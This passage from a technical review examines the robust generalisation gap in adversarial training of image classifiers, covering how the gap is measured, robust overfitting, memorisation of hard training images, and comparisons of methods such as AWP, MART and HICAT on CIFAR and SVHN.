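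Rice and colleagues also calculate their two figures differently, averaging the final error over the last five epochs but taking the best error from the single epoch where it was lowest. Picking the lowest of many noisy values favours checkpoints that happened to score well on these particular test images. Suppose ten checkpoints have the same true accuracy, and chance moves their measured accuracies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest measured accuracy will then be about 0.46 points too high on average. If the experimenter used the test images to choose that checkpoint, its gap will look too small by the same amount.

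Researchers can avoid choosing the checkpoint on the test set by using separate validation images that are also kept out of training. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for this when they trained a ResNet-18. The checkpoint chosen on those images had a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself. The difference is 20 of the 10,000 test images, so choosing on the test set changed the result little in this run. Rice and colleagues point out that it is still bad practice because it leaks information from the test set.

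The training accuracy must then exclude the held-out images. If a network under attack correctly classifies 90% of the 49,000 images it trained on and 50% of the 1,000 held-out images, attacking all 50,000 gives a "training" accuracy of 89.2%, which makes the gap 0.8 points too small.

A difference between the best and final checkpoints doesn't always come from robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues added images without human labels to the training data, the best test error was 40.2% and the final average was 47.1%, with a spread of 4.32 points over the last five epochs. They attribute most of the difference to large swings between epochs. Chance in a test set of 10,000 images is far too small to explain swings of that size, so the network must have changed between epochs. The gap at the last epoch of such a run therefore depends heavily on when training stopped.

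### Sampling error

The standard error of test accuracy follows from scoring each image 1 if the network resists the attack on it and 0 if it doesn't. If p is the accuracy on the whole distribution, this score has variance p(1 − p), and averaging over n independent images divides the variance by n. Since p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2,

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\ \le\ \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}.$$

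The limit on the right is 0.50 percentage points for each CIFAR dataset and 0.31 points for SVHN, which has more test images. An accuracy of 60% on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.49 points, so the limit is a good approximation of the standard error for most robust networks.

An experimenter can save time by attacking only a random 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but the training accuracy then has a sampling error too. At a training accuracy of 65% and a test accuracy of 60%, the standard error of the gap rises from 0.49 to 0.65 points.

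On CIFAR-10, Luo and colleagues report gaps of 3.51 points for DHAT and 2.86 for HICAT. Each has a standard error of about 0.49 points. The 95% intervals overlap widely, running from about 2.6 to 4.5 points for DHAT and from about 1.9 to 3.8 for HICAT. If the two networks had been tested on separate sets of images, the difference of 0.65 points would have a standard error of 0.69, and chance alone could easily explain it.

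But both networks faced the same 10,000 test images, and many of those images are easy or hard for both. Such images don't contribute to the difference, so a paired comparison is the right one. For each image, subtract DHAT's result from HICAT's, which gives 1, 0 or −1. If d is the share of images that exactly one network gets right and δ is the difference in test accuracy, the standard error of that difference is

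$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}}.$$

Here δ is 1.38 points, or 0.0138. The published accuracies don't reveal d, but it is easy to see how much depends on it:

| Images that exactly one network gets right | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the difference in gaps (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.21 to 1.09 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.03 to 1.27 |
| 20% | 0.45 | −0.23 to 1.53 |

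The difference in gaps is distinguishable from zero only if the networks differ on fewer than about 11% of the test images. The evidence that HICAT improves test accuracy is stronger, because its 1.38-point lead is twice the standard error even without pairing. HICAT's training accuracy is also 0.73 points higher, so the gap narrows by only about half as much as test accuracy improves.

### Variation between training runs

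These calculations treat the two networks as fixed, so they don't show whether one network's training method would produce a smaller gap if both networks were trained again. A new random seed changes the initial weights, the order of the images and the random starts of the attack, so both training and test accuracy may change. If the gap varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.71 points, however large the test set was.

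Test error fluctuates even within a single run. Rice and colleagues report a spread of about 0.4 points over the last five epochs of ordinary adversarial training on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This suggests that differences of half a point need to be confirmed with repeated runs, although the spread doesn't measure variation between seeds.

Luo and colleagues report a single figure for each method and don't report how much it varies between seeds. But HICAT has a smaller gap than DHAT on every dataset and architecture where they compare the two, which is better evidence than the one comparison on CIFAR-10, although some of the differences are as small as 0.13 points.

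### What RobustBench publishes

RobustBench's maintainers test networks from many papers with the same attack, so the figures are comparable. According to Croce and colleagues (2021), each entry lists the source paper and its venue, the architecture, the standard and robust accuracy, and notes such as whether the developers used extra data. The list doesn't include training accuracy, so a reader can't calculate the gap from the leaderboard. RobustBench has leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, but not for SVHN.

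However, RobustBench also offers many of the networks for download. In 2021 these included 39 of the 63 CIFAR-10 networks on the L∞ leaderboard and all 14 for CIFAR-100. Anyone can attack them on the training images to measure their robust accuracy there, and Kim and colleagues used more than 100 RobustBench networks to check their findings. The developers chose which checkpoints to share, so the gaps may reflect different rules for stopping training. For networks that used extra data, the experimenter must decide whether the added images count as training data.

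Croce and colleagues do plot a generalisation gap in their paper, in an analysis of privacy. They ask how well an outsider could guess whether an image was in the training set from the network's response to an adversarial version of it. A simple strategy is to guess "training" whenever the network classifies the image correctly. With equal numbers of training and test images, this guess is right with probability

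$$\tfrac12 A_{\text{train}}+\tfrac12\,(1-A_{\text{test}})=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,G,$$

where A stands for accuracy and G for the gap. A network with a gap of 40 points would give away membership 70% of the time. Croce and colleagues found that using the network's confidence as well did little better than this baseline, so the gap largely determined how much a network leaked about its training set.

### What to report with a gap

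Another researcher can reproduce and interpret a gap only if the paper states:

- both accuracies as well as the gap;
- the norm and radius of the perturbations;
- the attack and its code, including the loss, step size and number of restarts ("PGD-10" specifies only the number of steps);
- how many images from each set the experimenter attacked, and whether the training images include held-out or added ones;
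- whether training accuracy comes from a fresh attack on the frozen network or from the training log;
- which checkpoint the figures describe, which images the developer used to choose it, and whether its weights are a running average;
- the number of training runs and the spread between them.

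## How the gap grows during training

An untrained network has almost no gap because it performs at about chance level on both training and test images. The gap grows as the network learns, and it often widens sharply after the developer first lowers the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. From then on, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on training images but gets worse at resisting them on test images.

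### One run on CIFAR-10

Rice and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against PGD-10 for 200 epochs. They started with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Training looked normal until the first cut. Shortly after it, the robust test error fell to 43.2%, its lowest value in the run. It then rose while the training error kept falling, and it averaged 51.4% over the last five epochs. That increase amounts to about 820 more misclassified images out of the 10,000 in the test set.

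While robust error rose, the error on unaltered test images fell from 13.9% at the checkpoint with the lowest robust error to 13.4% at the end of training. A developer who tracked only standard accuracy would have concluded that the extra training had helped slightly.

Rice and colleagues tabulate test errors but show the training error only as a curve, so the table gives only a minimum for how much the gap grew. Test accuracy fell by 8.2 points while training accuracy rose over the same epochs, so the gap widened by more than 8.2 points.

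In a similar experiment, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained ten ResNet-18 networks with the same learning-rate schedule and attacked every training image at each network's most robust epoch. All ten networks classified the same 25,927 of the 50,000 images correctly and the same 8,360 incorrectly, so their average robust training accuracy was between 51.9% and 83.3%. Test accuracy at this peak averaged 44.6%, so the average gap was between about 7 and 39 points. The ResNet-18 baseline of Stutz and colleagues had a gap of 52.1 points at the end of training. The recipes and attacks differ, but the comparison suggests that the gap grows by more than ten points after the peak.

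The fall in robust test accuracy is smaller than the share of images that lose robustness, because other images gain it. In Lee and Chung's networks, 10.2% of test images were robust at the best checkpoint but not at the final one, and 3.3% changed in the opposite direction. The final networks still classified more than 95% of the images that lost robustness correctly without a perturbation, but almost none at a radius of 8/255.

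### The drop on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on all three datasets at a radius of 8/255:

| | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet | ResNet-18 |
| Starting learning rate | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Best robust test error (%) | 39.0 | 43.2 | 71.9 |
| Final robust test error (%) | 45.6 | 51.4 | 78.6 |
| Best robust accuracy (%) | 61.0 | 56.8 | 28.1 |
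| Best-to-final drop (points) | 6.6 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Drop as a share of best accuracy (%) | 10.8 | 14.4 | 23.8 |

Robust accuracy drops by almost the same number of points on SVHN and CIFAR-100, but the CIFAR-100 network loses nearly a quarter of its best robust accuracy and the SVHN network about a tenth. The CIFAR-10 network is larger than the other two, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the dataset.

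On SVHN, the test error began to rise before any cut in the learning rate. Rice and colleagues think the likely reason is the run's lower starting rate. In their view, robust overfitting begins once the rate is below some threshold, even without a sudden cut, and this run started below it.

They also tried gentler schedules on CIFAR-10, lowering the learning rate in many small steps, in a straight line or along a cosine curve. The test error curves were smoother but still turned upwards, and each schedule's best checkpoint was less robust than the best one after a sudden cut. The best test error also depended on the size of the cut. With a ResNet-18 and a starting rate of 0.1, it was 46.0% after a cut to 0.006, 46.7% after a cut to 0.01 and 49.3% after a cut to 0.05. The sudden cut seems to produce both the most robust checkpoint and the decline in robustness that follows.

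Rice and colleagues varied the width of their wide residual networks and found a clear difference in test error between the best and final checkpoints at every size, so using a smaller network doesn't solve the problem. Wider networks still reached lower best test errors. Making a network larger therefore has a different effect from training it for longer, although both let it fit the training images more closely.

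### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is early stopping, in which the developer attacks a set of held-out images after each epoch and keeps the weights that did best on them. This narrows the gap because those weights come from before test accuracy falls and training accuracy rises further.

Suppose a network has a robust accuracy of 70% on training images and 57% on test images at its best checkpoint, and 90% and 49% at the end of training. Early stopping at the best checkpoint reduces the gap from 41 points to 13. Only 8 points of that 28-point reduction come from higher robust accuracy on test images, and the other 20 come from lower robust accuracy on training images.

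Some published progress in robust error depended on early stopping. The TRADES method had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers took as a substantial improvement over plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that this result depended on picking an early checkpoint. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 42.3% on the same architecture when tested with the TRADES attack.

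They then tested whether standard remedies for overfitting could replace early stopping, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Best robust test error (%) | Final robust test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty on the weights | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| L2 penalty on the weights | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |

Early stopping on held-out images gave an error of 46.9%, lower than any of the final errors. Weak versions of these methods didn't prevent robust overfitting, while strong ones kept the network from fitting the training images well enough. Combining them with early stopping brought little further improvement.

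Early stopping removes the best-to-final drop, but a large gap can remain. Lee and Chung report both quantities for adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns to match a robust teacher's output probabilities instead of the plain labels. Averaged over five distillation methods, the final gap was 53.2 points and the drop was 7.2 points when the teacher was very confident on hard images. With a much less confident teacher, the drop was only 0.5 points, but the gap was still 28.1 points.

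### Catastrophic overfitting

Networks trained on single-step FGSM examples can also suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which they resist FGSM but not PGD. This failure shows up under a PGD attack even on the training images. Robust overfitting shows up only on held-out images, because the network still resists the attack on its training images.

Robust overfitting widens the measured gap, whereas catastrophic overfitting can bring the PGD gap close to zero because the network then fails against PGD on both training and test images.

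Rice and colleagues saw both catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting in FGSM training at a radius of 8/255. With the recommended step size of 10/255, a full-length run ended in catastrophic overfitting. A smaller step of 7/255 prevented catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting, as the robust test error still rose from 53.7% at its best to 59.8% at the end of training.

Rice and colleagues avoided robust overfitting with a shorter run and a different schedule. Over 50 epochs, they raised the learning rate steadily to 0.2 and then lowered it again. The final error was 53.2%, about the same as that of the best checkpoint in the longer run. Training for too few epochs left the network undertrained, and training for too many brought robust overfitting back.

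### A larger perturbation radius

Robust overfitting gets worse as the perturbation radius grows. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, plotted training and test robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for radii of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. The late decline in test robust accuracy was relatively mild at 2/255 and more severe at the larger radii. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, trained ResNet-18 networks at radii from 0 to 10/255 and tested each at its training radius. They found no robust overfitting at small radii and a clear decline at large ones.

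Lee and Chung's counts suggest why. For each radius, they trained ten ResNet-18 networks with ordinary adversarial training and counted the training images that all ten got right or all ten got wrong under attack, each at its most robust epoch:

| Radius | Right in all ten networks | Wrong in all ten networks | Share wrong in all ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44,361 | 106 | 0.2 |
| 4/255 | 38,299 | 1,130 | 2.3 |
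| 6/255 | 31,395 | 4,215 | 8.4 |
| 8/255 | 25,927 | 8,360 | 16.7 |
| 10/255 | 22,485 | 12,323 | 24.6 |

The last column gives the most these images could later add to training accuracy. If a network then fit all of them without becoming more accurate on new images, the gap would widen by 0.2 points at a radius of 2/255 and 16.7 points at 8/255.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a larger gap. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, ask how much the trained network would change if one training image were replaced by another. If the answer is "very little", the network can't depend heavily on any single image, and its expected loss on new images must be close to its loss on the training images. For a convex loss, one pass through the data and a constant learning rate α, their bound has the form

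$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap in loss}]\ \le\ 2\epsilon L_z L\alpha T+\frac{C}{n},$$

where T is the number of updates and n the number of training images. L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, L_z limits how fast its gradient changes with the image, and C collects the remaining terms.

The bound depends on the radius ε because a small change in the weights can change which perturbation is worst. The gradient of the adversarial loss can then jump by up to 2εL_z, even if the gradient of the ordinary loss changes smoothly. These jumps can push apart the weights of two networks whose training sets differ in only one image. They can occur on any image, not only the one that differs, so the term with ε isn't divided by n.

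The bound grows with the radius and the number of updates, which is consistent with the experiments. But an upper bound can grow while the true gap stays the same, and the loss of a deep network isn't convex in its weights. Wang and colleagues also prove a bound for non-convex losses, under stronger smoothness assumptions, and it too grows with the radius.

### Memorising hard images

Two studies from 2026 trace much of the late rise in training accuracy to images that the network can fit only by memorising them. The network learns details of each one that let it resist attacks on that image but don't help it on others.

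Lee and Chung trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. At their most robust epochs, all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images under PGD-10. Lee and Chung call these images "robustly unlearnable", but whether an image qualifies depends on the network. With a larger wide residual network, the number fell to 1,559, so the images can't all be mislabelled or corrupted.

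In their random-label test, Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of these images, left all other labels correct and trained a ResNet-18 by ordinary adversarial training. Robust test accuracy followed nearly the same path as with the correct labels, including the late decline, which suggests that the network normally learns little of use from these images. The network reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the shuffled images, measured against their new labels. When Lee and Chung instead shuffled the labels of an equal number of images that all 60 networks had classified correctly, test accuracy fell severely.

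These 5,217 images are 10.4% of the training set, and networks like these get all of them wrong at the most robust epoch. If a network then fits nearly all of them by the end of training, as it did with the shuffled labels, the gap widens because training accuracy rises by about 10 points without any benefit on new images.

The random-label test doesn't show that these images cause the fall in test accuracy, since the fall was the same with correct and shuffled labels. Lee and Chung tested this separately by replacing up to 20% of the learnable images in their training sets with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images increased, test accuracy fell more steeply late in training and the gap grew.

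Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, chose their hard images differently, by how often networks misclassified each image during training. They trained one network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and another without the 5,000 hardest. Robust accuracy on those 5,000 images reached up to 100% for the first network and was 0% for the second. Some of this difference comes from how the images were selected, because images that networks often misclassify are likely to be hard for a network that has never seen them. When they left out the 5,000 easiest images instead, the network still classified many of them correctly under attack.

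Robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images began to rise at the first learning-rate cut, when robust test accuracy began to fall. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images hardly changed.

Lee and colleagues then trained networks on only 10,000 images, either the easiest or the hardest:

| Training images | Ordinary training, standard accuracy (%) | Adversarial training, standard accuracy (%) | Adversarial training, robust accuracy (%) |
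|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46 | 61.63 | 39.56 |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60 | 19.92 | 8.68 |

The hard images were almost as useful as the easy ones for ordinary training but nearly useless for adversarial training, where robust accuracy was below the 10% that a constant guess would achieve. Lee and colleagues also repeated the label test on their own selection of images. Random labels on the 5,000 hardest images barely changed robust test accuracy, while random labels on the 5,000 easiest reduced it throughout training.

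Removing hard images from training had a smaller and less consistent effect. Removing the 10,000 hardest raised robust test accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered standard accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%. In another comparison, removing the hardest 10% of images raised robust accuracy by 0.76 points under A3, a stronger attack than PGD, but lowered it by 0.26 points under PGD. Changes this small could be due to chance in training, so the main evidence for memorisation is from the label tests and the left-out images.

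### A rival explanation

Yu and colleagues attribute the growing gap to training images with a small loss, which the network already classifies correctly and confidently under attack. As the network becomes more robust, perturbations within a fixed radius become too weak to make these images hard to classify. They argue that fitting such images even more closely makes the network less robust on new ones.

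To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 and removed images according to their loss. Removing small-loss images eliminated the late decline in test accuracy. When they removed large-loss images at epoch 100, just before the decline normally starts, it still occurred. This is a problem for the memorisation account, because hard images should have a large loss at that point, so removing them should have reduced the decline.

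Yu and colleagues separated the images whose loss was already small before the learning-rate cut from those whose loss became small afterwards, and found that the second group caused most of the decline. A memorised image would belong to the second group, because its loss stays large until the network memorises it. Removing small-loss images may therefore work partly because it stops the network from fully memorising them, which would bring the two accounts closer together.

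That still doesn't explain why the decline occurred even after large-loss images were removed. The network may have then memorised the hardest remaining images, but neither 2026 study tests this directly. The 1.56-point gain from removing the 10,000 hardest images is also much smaller than the 7 to 8 point drops in ordinary runs, although the attacks and training recipes differ. Memorisation is a good explanation for why training accuracy keeps rising, but it may explain only part of the fall in test accuracy. Other researchers connect that fall to how sharply the loss rises around the final weights.

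## How the gap differs between training methods

Published robust generalisation gaps on CIFAR-10 range from under 3 points to over 50. The gap depends on the training method, but also on the length of training and the checkpoint measured, so methods should be compared with those two held fixed. Luo and colleagues compared eight methods using the same network and training schedule, and their own method, HICAT, scored best.

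### Eight methods on one network

All eight networks are WRN-28-10s, wide residual networks with 28 layers and ten times the usual width. Luo and colleagues trained each one for 100 epochs against PGD-10 at a radius of 8/255, and cut the learning rate at epochs 80 and 90. They report these test accuracies and gaps:

| Method | CIFAR-10 PGD-10 (%) | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-10 gap (points) | CIFAR-100 PGD-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100 gap (points) |
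|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 56.25 | 50.67 | 9.52 | 32.06 | 27.25 | 9.96 |
| AWP | 57.80 | 51.90 | 6.90 | 34.01 | 28.90 | 7.87 |
| FSR | 56.69 | 51.74 | 7.42 | 32.93 | 27.04 | 7.84 |
| CFA | 57.87 | 51.85 | 10.36 | 33.10 | 28.04 | 10.47 |
| UIAT | 58.66 | 52.17 | 7.92 | 34.27 | 29.03 | 11.70 |
| SGLR | 57.53 | 52.07 | 9.38 | 33.43 | 28.50 | 15.67 |
| DHAT | 60.49 | 53.10 | 3.51 | 35.82 | 30.17 | 4.24 |
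| HICAT | 61.87 | 54.56 | 2.86 | 37.29 | 31.24 | 3.12 |

HICAT has the smallest gap and the highest robust accuracy on both datasets. The largest gap belongs to CFA on CIFAR-10 and to SGLR on CIFAR-100. (CFA adjusts the training settings for each class separately, and FSR tries to recover useful information from features that an attack can easily change.)

The comparison isn't independent of HICAT's developers. The same research group introduced DHAT in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2024), which contains the same figures for the other seven methods. The two papers therefore provide only one set of measurements for those methods.

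Neither paper states whether its gaps come from the best or the final checkpoint, and this could matter more than the choice of method. In *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 by plain adversarial training for 200 epochs. Its gap at the last checkpoint was 50.82 points, about five times the largest CIFAR-10 gap in the table. They trained for 100 epochs after the first learning-rate cut, while Luo and colleagues trained for only 20. The smaller gaps in the table could come from this shorter schedule, from selecting the best checkpoint or from the methods themselves. A row for plain adversarial training would have helped to separate these explanations, but the table does not have one.

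### Reweighting the loss: MART

MART changes how much each training image contributes to the loss. In the notation of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of robust training methods, its loss for one image is

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)+\lambda\,\big(1-p_\theta(y\mid x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term is the usual adversarial loss. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the perturbation moves the predicted probabilities. This divergence is multiplied by a constant λ and by one minus the probability that the network gives the correct class on the unperturbed image. A probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.1λ, while a probability of 0.2 gives 0.8λ, so the same divergence counts eight times as much.

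MART's weighted KL term could narrow or widen the gap. It rewards stable predictions without requiring a closer fit to the label, which should limit memorisation. But the weighting factor puts most weight on difficult images, and the network may be able to fit some of those only by memorising them. MART's gaps of 9.52 and 9.96 points are in the upper half of the table on CIFAR-10 and near the middle on CIFAR-100.

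### Perturbing the weights: AWP

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) addresses the sharpness of the loss around the trained weights. It adds a second maximisation to the training problem, over small changes v to the weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{v}\ \sum_i\max_{\delta_i\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big).$$

A training step then works as follows.

1. Attack the images in the batch as usual.
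2. Move the weights a short distance in a direction that raises the loss on the attacked images.
3. Compute the gradient at these worsened weights.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with that gradient.

When a network fits the training data only at very precise weights, its loss in step 3 is high, so the update moves it towards weights whose neighbours also give a low loss. If memorising individual images requires such precision, AWP should make memorising harder and reduce training accuracy more than test accuracy.

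Zhang, Gao and colleagues examined this sharpness directly by moving the weights of trained ResNet-18 networks along a random direction, attacking the training images again at each point and plotting the loss. The curves were fairly flat at the best checkpoint and steeper at the last one. This fits the idea that sharpness and the gap grow together, but it doesn't show that one causes the other.

AWP has the smallest CIFAR-10 gap in the table apart from DHAT and HICAT. On CIFAR-100 it is practically level with FSR.

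### Softening the labels: SGLR

Self-guided label refinement (SGLR) softens the training target, as label smoothing does, but uses the network's own predictions to do so. If the network gives a picture of a cat 60% for "cat" and 30% for "dog", an equal mix of the label and this prediction gives a target of 80% for "cat", 15% for "dog" and 5% for the other classes combined. The target improves as the network's predictions improve during training.

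Softer targets should reduce the pressure to memorise an ambiguous or mislabelled image, because the network no longer has to reach full confidence in the given label. But they don't necessarily narrow the gap in accuracy, because the network can still learn to rank the labelled class first. Label smoothing slightly widened that gap in Stutz and colleagues' experiments. SGLR's gap is the third largest in the table on CIFAR-10 and the largest on CIFAR-100.

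### Aligning with high-confidence examples: UIAT, DHAT and HICAT

UIAT, DHAT and HICAT all use inverse adversarial examples. These come from running the attack in reverse to find a small perturbation that lowers the loss, which makes the network more confident in the correct class.

1. Generate an ordinary adversarial example, within a radius of 8/255.
2. Generate an inverse adversarial example from the same image, within a smaller radius of 4/255.
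3. Train the network to classify the adversarial example correctly and to give it probabilities similar to those of the inverse example.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues argue that the inverse example is a biased guide. With attention maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to a prediction, they found that inverse perturbations shift a network's attention from the object to the background, and that UIAT strengthens this shift. DHAT tries to remove the background's contribution from the target. It keeps only the parts of the inverse example that the attention map marks as background, passes them through the network and subtracts the resulting scores from those of the whole image:

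$$z^*=z-z_B.$$

If the whole image scores 8 for "ship" and 3 for "airplane", and the sea and sky alone score 4 and 1, the corrected scores are 4 and 2, so the lead of "ship" falls from 5 to 2. A second term in DHAT encourages the scores of the whole image to point in a different direction from those of the background.

HICAT subtracts only part of the background scores, because a background can also be useful evidence. For each image, a small separate network estimates a number g between −1 (misleading background) and 1 (helpful background), and HICAT then uses

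$$z^*=z-\frac{1-g}{2}\,z_B.$$

With g = 0.5, HICAT subtracts a quarter of the background scores, and the ship's lead falls only to 4.25.

The estimate of g has a weakness. To get training targets for the small network, Luo and colleagues take the probability of the correct class on the full image, subtract the probability after replacing the object with noise, and divide the difference by its absolute value plus a small constant. The target is therefore nearly always close to 1 or −1. A value near 1 shows only that removing the object lowers the probability of the correct class, not that the background helps, although they interpret it to mean that the background is helpful or neutral.

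Their explanation of the gap applies only to background details specific to particular training images. CIFAR-10's training and test images come from the same source, so if ships usually appear on water in one set, they do in the other. Relying on water as a clue then helps on both sets and needn't widen the gap.

The HICAT ablation suggests that the choice of g matters. With g fixed at 0 for every image, HICAT's CIFAR-10 gap was 4.85 points. Using one average value per class reduced it to 3.22, and estimating g for each image reduced it to 2.86. PGD-10 accuracy on the test images rose from 60.04% to 61.25% and then 61.87%. If the gaps were also measured with PGD-10, most of the narrowing came from better test accuracy.

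### Splitting the difference between SGLR and HICAT

If the gaps are PGD-10 gaps, as Luo and colleagues state, adding them to the test accuracies gives CIFAR-10 training accuracies of 66.91% for SGLR and 64.73% for HICAT. HICAT's gap is 6.52 points smaller. About two thirds of that difference (4.34 points) comes from higher test accuracy, and the rest (2.18 points) comes from lower training accuracy.

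The proportions are reversed on CIFAR-100. HICAT's gap is 12.55 points smaller than SGLR's, but only 3.86 of those points come from higher test accuracy. The other 8.69 come from lower training accuracy.

There is some doubt about the attack behind these gaps, however. In a separate table, Zhang, Weng and colleagues give DHAT an AutoAttack accuracy of 56.61% on the training images and 53.10% on the test images. The difference is exactly 3.51 points, which is the figure that Luo and colleagues describe as a PGD-10 gap. Another row gives 61.45% and 52.07%, which differ by SGLR's 9.38 points, although the label on that row is UIAT. If all the gaps are AutoAttack gaps, the split changes:

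| Dataset | Attack assumed | Difference in gap (points) | From higher test accuracy | From lower training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-10 | 6.52 | 4.34 | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 6.52 | 2.49 | 4.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-10 | 12.55 | 3.86 | 8.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | 12.55 | 2.74 | 9.81 |

HICAT is more robust than SGLR on test images under either attack. But better test accuracy could account for 67% or 38% of the CIFAR-10 difference, depending on which paper's description of the measurement is correct.

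Other pairs of methods avoid this problem because their test accuracies are close under both attacks. On CIFAR-10, the test accuracies of CFA and AWP differ by 0.07 points under PGD-10 and 0.05 under AutoAttack, but CFA's gap is 3.46 points larger. Almost all of this difference in gap comes from CFA fitting the training images better.

A method can also improve robustness while widening the gap. When Zhang, Weng and colleagues combined DHAT with CFA, the CIFAR-10 gap grew from 3.51 to 6.33 points, while test accuracy rose by 2.18 points under PGD-10 and 0.95 under AutoAttack. The combination has a higher PGD-10 accuracy (62.67%) than HICAT, but HICAT does better under AutoAttack. Luo and colleagues left this combination out of their comparison.

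### Other irregularities in the published figures

Another inconsistency between the two papers makes the comparison less reliable. On ResNet-18, Luo and colleagues report that the full HICAT method has a standard accuracy of 79.28%, a PGD-10 accuracy of 57.21% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 50.25%. Zhang, Weng and colleagues report the same three accuracies for the full DHAT method, but a gap of 0.81 points instead of 2.07. Two different methods are very unlikely to match to two decimal places on all three accuracies, so at least one row of results is probably wrong.

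The SVHN results are also odd. Luo and colleagues tested MART, UIAT, DHAT and HICAT on SVHN, and each method's AutoAttack accuracy is exactly 19.67 points higher there than on CIFAR-10. Separate training runs on different images should not reproduce the differences between methods this precisely. The runs with added generated images show a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where seven of the eight methods score exactly 2.50 points higher under AutoAttack with a WRN-28-10 than with a ResNet-18.

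Luo and colleagues don't explain these patterns. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 columns of the main comparison don't differ by a constant offset, so those figures may be sound. But the SVHN results can't independently confirm HICAT's lead, and another group needs to replicate the whole ranking.

### Consistency with a mean teacher

Zhang, Gao and colleagues report much larger gaps, and they specify the checkpoint. They borrow a technique called mean teacher from semi-supervised learning, where only some of the training images have labels. It uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student trains on adversarial examples, while the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. At each update, the student's current weights make up 0.1% of the new average.

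The student's loss has an extra term, the squared difference between its predictions on the adversarial example and the teacher's predictions on the unperturbed image. On CIFAR-10, the gap stayed close to zero for the first 100 epochs and began to grow after the first learning-rate cut, so the extra term was switched on at that point. The teacher is used as the final network.

They trained ResNet-18 networks at a radius of 8/255 on all three datasets:

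| Dataset | Method | Best PGD-10 test accuracy (%) | Best AutoAttack test accuracy (%) | PGD-10 gap at last checkpoint (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain adversarial training | 52.25 | 46.96 | 42.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | With mean teacher | 56.25 | 50.75 | 17.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain adversarial training | 28.78 | 24.13 | 69.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | With mean teacher | 30.22 | 26.03 | 36.11 |
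| SVHN | Plain adversarial training | 54.36 | 46.41 | 48.59 |
| SVHN | With mean teacher | 60.61 | 50.71 | 26.53 |

The reported decrease of "24.64%" in the CIFAR-10 gap is a difference in percentage points (42.05 minus 17.41). The relative reduction is about 59%. On CIFAR-100 the gap shrinks by 32.94 points (48%), and on SVHN by 22.06 points (45%).

The 24.64 points can't be split exactly into training and test parts, because the test accuracies in the table are the highest that any checkpoint reached, while the gaps come from the last checkpoint. Adding a gap to a test accuracy therefore doesn't reliably give the training accuracy. For plain adversarial training on SVHN, the sum is an impossible 102.95%, so the final test accuracy must have been at least 2.95 points below the best.

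For CIFAR-10, it is still possible to roughly limit how much of the 24.64 points comes from higher test accuracy. If plain adversarial training lost 8 points between its best and last checkpoints, close to the 8.2-point drop that Rice and colleagues measured on a larger network, its final test accuracy would be 44.25%. The mean-teacher network can't have finished above its best accuracy of 56.25%, so higher test accuracy could account for at most 12.0 points. At least 12.6 points would then come from lower training accuracy. A larger drop in the baseline would raise the limit on test accuracy's contribution.

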